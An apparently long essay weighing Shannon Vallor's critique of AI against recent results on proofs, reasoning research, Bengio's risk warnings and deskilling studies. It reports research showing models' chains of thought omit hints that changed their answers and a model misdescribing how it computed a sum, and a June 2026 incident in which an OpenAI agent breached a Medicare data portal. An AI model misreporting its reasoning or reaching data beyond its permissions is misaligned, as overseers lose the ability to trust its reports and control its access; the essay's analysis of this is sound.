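In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a precise limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. If he was right, the error in the standard estimate for the number of primes below x grows no faster than about √x · log x. Mathematicians tried to prove this for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm the next day that every step is valid.

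No earlier text contained this proof, so Claude could not have reflected it. But Claude shares the credit with Alpöge. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Vallor could say that the proof stays inside known patterns because it uses existing definitions and rules of inference, but by that standard human mathematicians have hardly ever gone beyond known patterns either. She had already conceded something close to this in the lecture when, answering a question, she praised AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, for solving a problem that might have taken people decades or centuries. The shapes it predicts for unstudied proteins are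 new, even if the regularities behind them are not. The claim that models can't go beyond existing patterns is false if a "pattern" means a particular solution. If it means something as broad as the rules of mathematics, the claim may be true, but it no longer distinguishes machines from people.

Reinforcement learning helps explain why the comparison fits current models less well than it fit GPT-3. Ordinary training uses the next word a person wrote as its target, but reinforcement learning on checked outcomes doesn't need human text to match. Suppose a model attempts a programming problem sixteen times, and a test program scores the three attempts that work 1 and the rest 0. Training then makes the steps of those three attempts more probable, even if they used a method nobody had written down.

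In Vallor's mirror comparison, the data that shapes a model comes from people. In this kind of training, some of it comes from the model's own attempts and whether they worked. People still wrote the problem and the test, and the model started from human text, so human data remains a large part of what shapes it. But the test only defines success, and it contains no solution for the model to reflect.

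This kind of training works best where a program can check the answer. Nobody has such a program for novels, so models may keep producing the "weirdly generic" essays and songs that Vallor complains about even after her claim about patterns no longer holds. Her experiment doesn't show much either way, because naming a style of art that nobody has invented means inventing one, and most people would do badly at that in ten minutes.

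Part of her claim concerns choice, which mathematical results don't test. People can drop a lifelong commitment or change their politics, and she says they make new things matter by choosing them. In her view, an AI storyteller has nothing at stake because it has no future to make for itself. The Riemann proof fits this to some extent. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge had cared about the problem since his student days, and that his attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". So mathematicians have a complete proof of the theorem that they can't yet follow.

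### Whether models make up their explanations

When o1 appeared in September 2024, Vallor called it "a kind of meta-mimicry", as Sigal Samuel reported in *Is AI really thinking and reasoning* (2025). She meant that earlier models imitated what people write, while o1 imitated the process by which people come to write it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk analyst, accepted that the models do some of this and objected only to the word "just" in "just meta-mimicry". She compared the models to a diligent student who has memorised 500 equations and reasons a little about which ones apply.

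Vallor told Nautilus that a model asked how it reached a conclusion will invent a chain of thought that is "entirely post hoc". That can be true of an explanation requested after the answer. But a reasoning model produces its chain of thought first and processes it when producing the answer, so the chain could affect the result. David Bau, a computer scientist, told Yascha Mounk that these chains emerged from reinforcement learning, in which models somehow learned that writing things down partway through helps them solve more puzzles. It is still an open question whether the written words themselves cause the improvement.

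There is good evidence that the steps a model writes out are sometimes not what produces its answer. Samuel describes an experiment in which models printed rows of dots in place of written steps and solved problems better than they did without the dots, because each extra dot gave the model more computation. The researchers had to train the models specially for this, so the result shows what is possible more than what usually happens. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers a study in which researchers cut out half of a model's chain of thought and its performance barely suffered. One of them, Weiyan Shi, warned that the chains "may not be linked to the final output". The remaining half may still have been essential, though, just as a student may need only some of the notes they write in the margin of an exam.

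Researchers at Anthropic tested the match more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, so the written reasoning usually left out something that had changed the answer. This supports Vallor, although a chain of thought that omits one influence can still include other steps that affected the answer.

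Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the standard school method. Its explanation is a clear example of the kind of made-up route Vallor describes.

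The same study contains evidence against her view. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step that functioned as a step in an inference, though Vallor can still call it a statistical association.

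People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. They were wrong about why they had chosen, yet nobody concludes that they had no minds. A false account of how an answer came about shows that the speaker lacks insight into the process, but it doesn't show that the process involved no thinking.

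*"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied whether chains of thought are accurate by comparing inputs with outputs, and have rarely tried to define reasoning. Vallor does offer a definition, saying that reasoning requires concepts and thinking requires experience. By that standard, a model whose written steps matched its computation perfectly would still not be thinking. Her view of machine minds therefore doesn't depend on the results of these studies.

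## The 2024 essay on "superhuman" AI and the harm Vallor fears

*The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor's Noema essay of 23 May 2024, describes an exchange with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. At a machine learning conference in September 2023, Vallor gave a keynote against talk of "superhuman" AI, and Bengio used the term heavily in the talk that followed. During questions, she asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. He interrupted her to ask, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" He then asked why a silicon machine couldn't perform any of the brain's computations. Later he asked to return to her question and seemed to want common ground. Vallor writes that she still isn't sure whether he really believes people are only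 machines for completing tasks.

That account is Vallor's, and it gives Bengio two sentences. A paper he had co-written a month earlier with Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a fuller idea of his position. They checked AI systems against several scientific theories of consciousness, concluded that no current system was conscious, and saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the theories' criteria. They took as a working assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Bengio and Vallor could both be right, because his question about silicon concerns machines that someone might build, while she had asked about the products on sale.

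They may also disagree less about brains than the exchange suggests. Vallor thinks computational theories of mind are mistaken or incomplete, but she finds it conceivable that brains do "some kind of biological computation". She even writes in *The AI Mirror* that people are "machines of a biological sort", as a reviewer for the Christian magazine Comment points out. She was shocked by the further idea that human intelligence consists of completing tasks, which doesn't follow from the brain's being a machine. Even if people are machines, they still play with their children, and Vallor says that anyone who treats this as a problem to solve efficiently is "doing it wrong".

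### From a word to a view of people

Vallor takes "superhuman" to mean "human, but more so", and her example is Superman. He flies and lifts heavy things, as rockets and forklifts do, but he is superhuman because he also loves, grieves and doubts, all more intensely than people do. Nobody calls cheetahs superhuman, though they outrun every human being. Vallor writes that an AI tool is "dark inside", so beating people at many tasks doesn't make it superhuman either.

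Vallor then turns to what the label does to people. On his website Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor objects that this definition assumes a human being is only a versatile machine for completing tasks. She thinks people absorb this assumption and come to see themselves as slow machines. She sees a sign of this in the listeners who tell her after talks that people are predictive machines too. She traces the attitude to the industrial age, when employers treated workers as inefficient machines to discard once their output fell. Labour and human rights movements spent a few hundred years resisting this treatment, and she fears that machines that produce language and pictures will undo their work.

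Both steps are weaker than she makes them sound. People have called chess programs superhuman for years, meaning that they beat every human player, and nobody infers that a chess program is like a person. Vallor herself distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from being superhuman. She could reply that "superhuman chess program" specifies the task while "superhuman AI" doesn't, which leaves listeners to imagine the rest. That is a fair complaint about the phrase, but a longer label that specified the task would fix it.

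Bengio's definition also doesn't imply what Vallor says it does. Saying that forklifts outperform people at lifting doesn't imply that people are forklifts. The definition could still encourage people to think of themselves that way, but that is a psychological claim, and her evidence for it is what she hears from audiences.

### Older definitions of AGI

Vallor says that for decades AI researchers defined artificial general intelligence by equivalence with human minds, and that OpenAI then led the way in changing the standard, which she calls a bait-and-switch. She quotes IBM's page on "strong AI" for the old standard, which requires "a self-aware consciousness". She quotes OpenAI's charter for the new one, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

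The history contradicts Vallor's account. John Searle introduced the phrase "strong AI" in his 1980 paper on the Chinese Room to name a claim about minds that he wanted to refute. Researchers more often defined their goals in terms of behaviour. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security. His definition compared such systems to the brain in complexity and speed, but it also required that they be usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human intelligence. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without mentioning experience.

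Even the reference to paid work is older than OpenAI, which published its charter in 2018. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test, under which a machine reaches human level when it can do the jobs people do for a living.

Vallor's objection to the definition doesn't depend on this history, though. Under a standard based on market value, looking after children counts when a nanny does it but not when a parent does. That is absurd as an account of intelligence, but OpenAI's charter uses the phrase more narrowly, to say what kind of system the company's mission is about. A system that could do most paid work would upend economies however it worked internally.

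### Whether Bengio's warnings need a machine with a mind

Vallor shares Bengio's concern about "powerful but unpredictable and unreliable AI systems" in critical infrastructure and defence, and she wants stricter governance of them. She points out that the case for this doesn't require the word "superhuman".

But his fears go further than hers. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration of how this could happen, a very capable AI is given the goal of making as many paper clips as possible, and it turns everything it can reach into paper clips. The AI could do this without feeling anything or having any sense of its place in the world, as long as its plans worked and its makers had failed to think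 through its goal. Vallor's observation that AI lacks the basic features of a human mind therefore doesn't rebut the warning.

To answer it, she has to show that the systems aren't capable enough, which she tries to do in the book. According to Comment, she says that today's models are hard to keep working and suffer from "model drift", a rapid loss of performance when real-world data differs from their training data. Unlike her remarks about inner experience, this claim can be disproved by later systems.

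On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in the journal *Science*, and described it in "Building Medical Superintelligence", a title of the kind Vallor dislikes. The system and a group of generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. These physicians had reference materials, unlike those in Microsoft's June 2025 study, who scored about 20%. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%. This is superiority at a task, as in Bengio's definition, and it doesn't require the system to know what being ill is like. Vallor could fairly add that diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work, and that the simulation didn't include telling a frightened patient the result.

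A more ambiguous case came in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November, in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach", that the Australian government hadn't learned of the breach until September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On Vallor's view, people had used an unreliable tool, and the delay in telling the government was also a human failure. On Bengio's view, a machine did something harmful that its makers hadn't wanted, whether or not it had a mind. The breach fits Bengio's worry somewhat better, because a weak program could not have got in. But it was far from a permanent loss of control over AI, and both of them could support responses such as tighter limits on what agents can access and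 faster reporting.

### Losing the practice of judgment

Vallor's main fear is that people will hand over their judgments to machines and then lose the ability to make them, which could happen even if the machines work perfectly. Vox's *Shannon Vallor says AI does present an existential risk* (2024) refers to the contrast with Bengio's fear in the rest of its title, "but not the one you think". In *The AI Mirror*, which Jasmine McNealy reviewed for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Vallor describes a "gradual erosion of human moral and political confidence in ourselves and one another". In her account, people repeatedly hear that they are slower, more biased and less reliable than machines, and eventually stop trusting their own judgment.

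Vallor bases her explanation of how the harm happens on Aristotle's view of virtues as habits. If automated reasoning takes away the occasions to practice them, the result is what she calls "moral deskilling". Suppose a manager lets software decide whom to lay off. The manager never has to weigh one colleague's long service against another's need, or defend the choice to either of them. After ten years, the manager is no better at such decisions than at the start, and may not notice when the software gets one badly wrong.

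The reviewer for Comment asks what could be wrong with handing unpleasant tasks to machines if, as Vallor says, people are machines themselves. But Vallor's argument depends only on the premise that people change through what they do, which can be true even if they are machines. For example, someone who drives everywhere gets out of shape either way.

A more serious difficulty is that practice can harm other people. If an AI system diagnoses hard cases correctly more than twice as often as physicians do, a hospital that leaves those cases to its physicians to keep them in practice will harm patients. Vallor's position is easier to defend for moral and political judgments, which are most of her examples, because nobody can score them the way diagnoses can be scored, at 83% against 36%. She doesn't say what to do when the machine's judgment is clearly better and the practice is still worth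 having.

### Experiments on deskilling

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested a small part of this on 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. They first gave 354 of them 15 fraction problems. They randomly assigned some to have GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, already loaded with each solution, so that typing "answer?" was enough to get it. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the group that had worked alone throughout. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

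Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in that comparison. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. As a result, they dropped about a quarter of the people who worked alone and only 3% of the AI group. The blogger Health Nerd (2026), in *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?*, calls the first experiment useless for this reason.

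When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 667 people, they screened both groups beforehand on problems without AI. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily have been chance. The result was clearer in a version with 201 people and reading comprehension questions, where the AI group solved 76% and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

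| Unaided test | AI group solved | Control group solved | AI group skipped | Control group skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, flawed screening | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Health Nerd thinks skipped questions explain nearly all of the remaining gap, meaning that people lost interest rather than ability. But skipping explains only about half of it. In the reading test, the control group answered 99% of the questions and got about 90% of those right, while the AI group answered 92% and got about 83% of those right. Seven points of the 13-point gap remain when counting only the questions people tried.

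He also suspects that people in the control group had ChatGPT open in another window. Some may have, but not all, because the control group did clearly worse than the AI group while the AI was available. His other suggestion, that people make less effort when someone takes a tool away, is harder to rule out. Liu and colleagues did give the later control groups a sidebar and then remove it, but it held only solutions they had already seen or general test-taking tips, and few people would miss those as much as GPT-5.

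How people used the AI seems to matter. In the repeated fractions experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been more diligent to begin with.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the test followed immediately. Newport (2026), in *The Good Thing About Hard Things*, is alarmed by the speed of the effect but notes that nobody knows whether it is permanent. He presumes the same people might do much better later, in a setting where AI help was clearly unavailable.

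Other studies suggest that some losses last longer. Knowledge at Wharton describes research by Hamsa Bastani and others in which students learned a game with AI help on demand. The students were still behind when tested weeks after the training. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors who had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found such a growth fell from about 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the clinics, but it followed experts doing their jobs rather than online participants paid three dollars.

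There is decent evidence that people who let AI do a task get worse at it, at least for a while. None of these studies measures moral or political judgment, where a decline would be harder to detect because there is no answer key. They also don't support what the essay says about vocabulary. Somebody who types "answer?" into a sidebar doesn't need to believe that the AI is superhuman or that people are slow machines. They do it because it is easier, and they would be just as tempted if everyone stopped saying "superhuman."

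### Her remedies and what reviewers made of them

Vallor takes some hope from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who argued in 1984 that people tend to reclaim an activity just when a technology has almost replaced it. Cooking revived as a skilled and sociable practice after the microwave arrived, and treadmills didn't end outdoor running. She thinks the emptiness of AI's products might provoke a similar revival of learning and the arts.

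Vallor wants AI used to clean up the environment, explore space, cut the cost of administration, repair infrastructure, model complex systems such as the climate, and expose corruption, and she would be glad if it meant nobody had to file another tax form. She also suggests making tax relief for wealthy corporations depend on how much they improve health, sustainability and social trust, but doesn't say how to measure this.

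Reviewers of *The AI Mirror* were least satisfied with Vallor's remedies. The Financial Times made it one of its summer books of 2024, and Vallor's website quotes its praise for a "witty, crystal-clear exposition of the real threat from AI". But the paper's reviewer found her remedies weak compared with the threats she describes. McNealy likewise calls the book "short on concrete recommendations", though she thinks it dispels myths about AI's supremacy. She notes that Vallor apologises for not writing a book about regulation. Vallor does at least argue that regulation and innovation are compatible, citing cars and aircraft, which kept improving under safety laws.

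The reviewer for Comment is harsher. Vallor writes that AI has a place in a sustainable future as long as its risks are "justly distributed" and its environmental footprint is "justifiable". He complains that she never says what would count as either. But he finds a useful rule in her remark that "we already have people to be people". It favours systems that do what humans are bad at, such as reading X-ray scans of ancient scrolls, over artificial therapists and teachers.

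Lee credits Vallor with turning the debate from what machines are to how people form themselves. The philosopher Daniel Story, in *Review of The AI Mirror*, doubts that the danger is as great as she thinks. She worries that people will mistake a mirror for an intelligent agent, and he answers that they may correct such confusions as the technology becomes familiar, as they have with earlier technologies. He may well be right about the confusion, but his answer is less reassuring about deskilling, because the students in the Wharton study weren't confused. One of them remarked that using the AI "won't win me games against humans later on", but they still clicked on it.

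Borgmann's examples are also limited, because the people who took up serious cooking after the microwave were those with the time and money for it, while many others kept heating ready meals. Vallor expects the same division in access to human attention. Being known by other people, she writes in the book, is "already a luxury of the privileged few", and everyone else is being offered AI as a substitute. A revival like the one in cooking could leave that division in place, with chatbots teaching the children of families who can't pay for human teachers.
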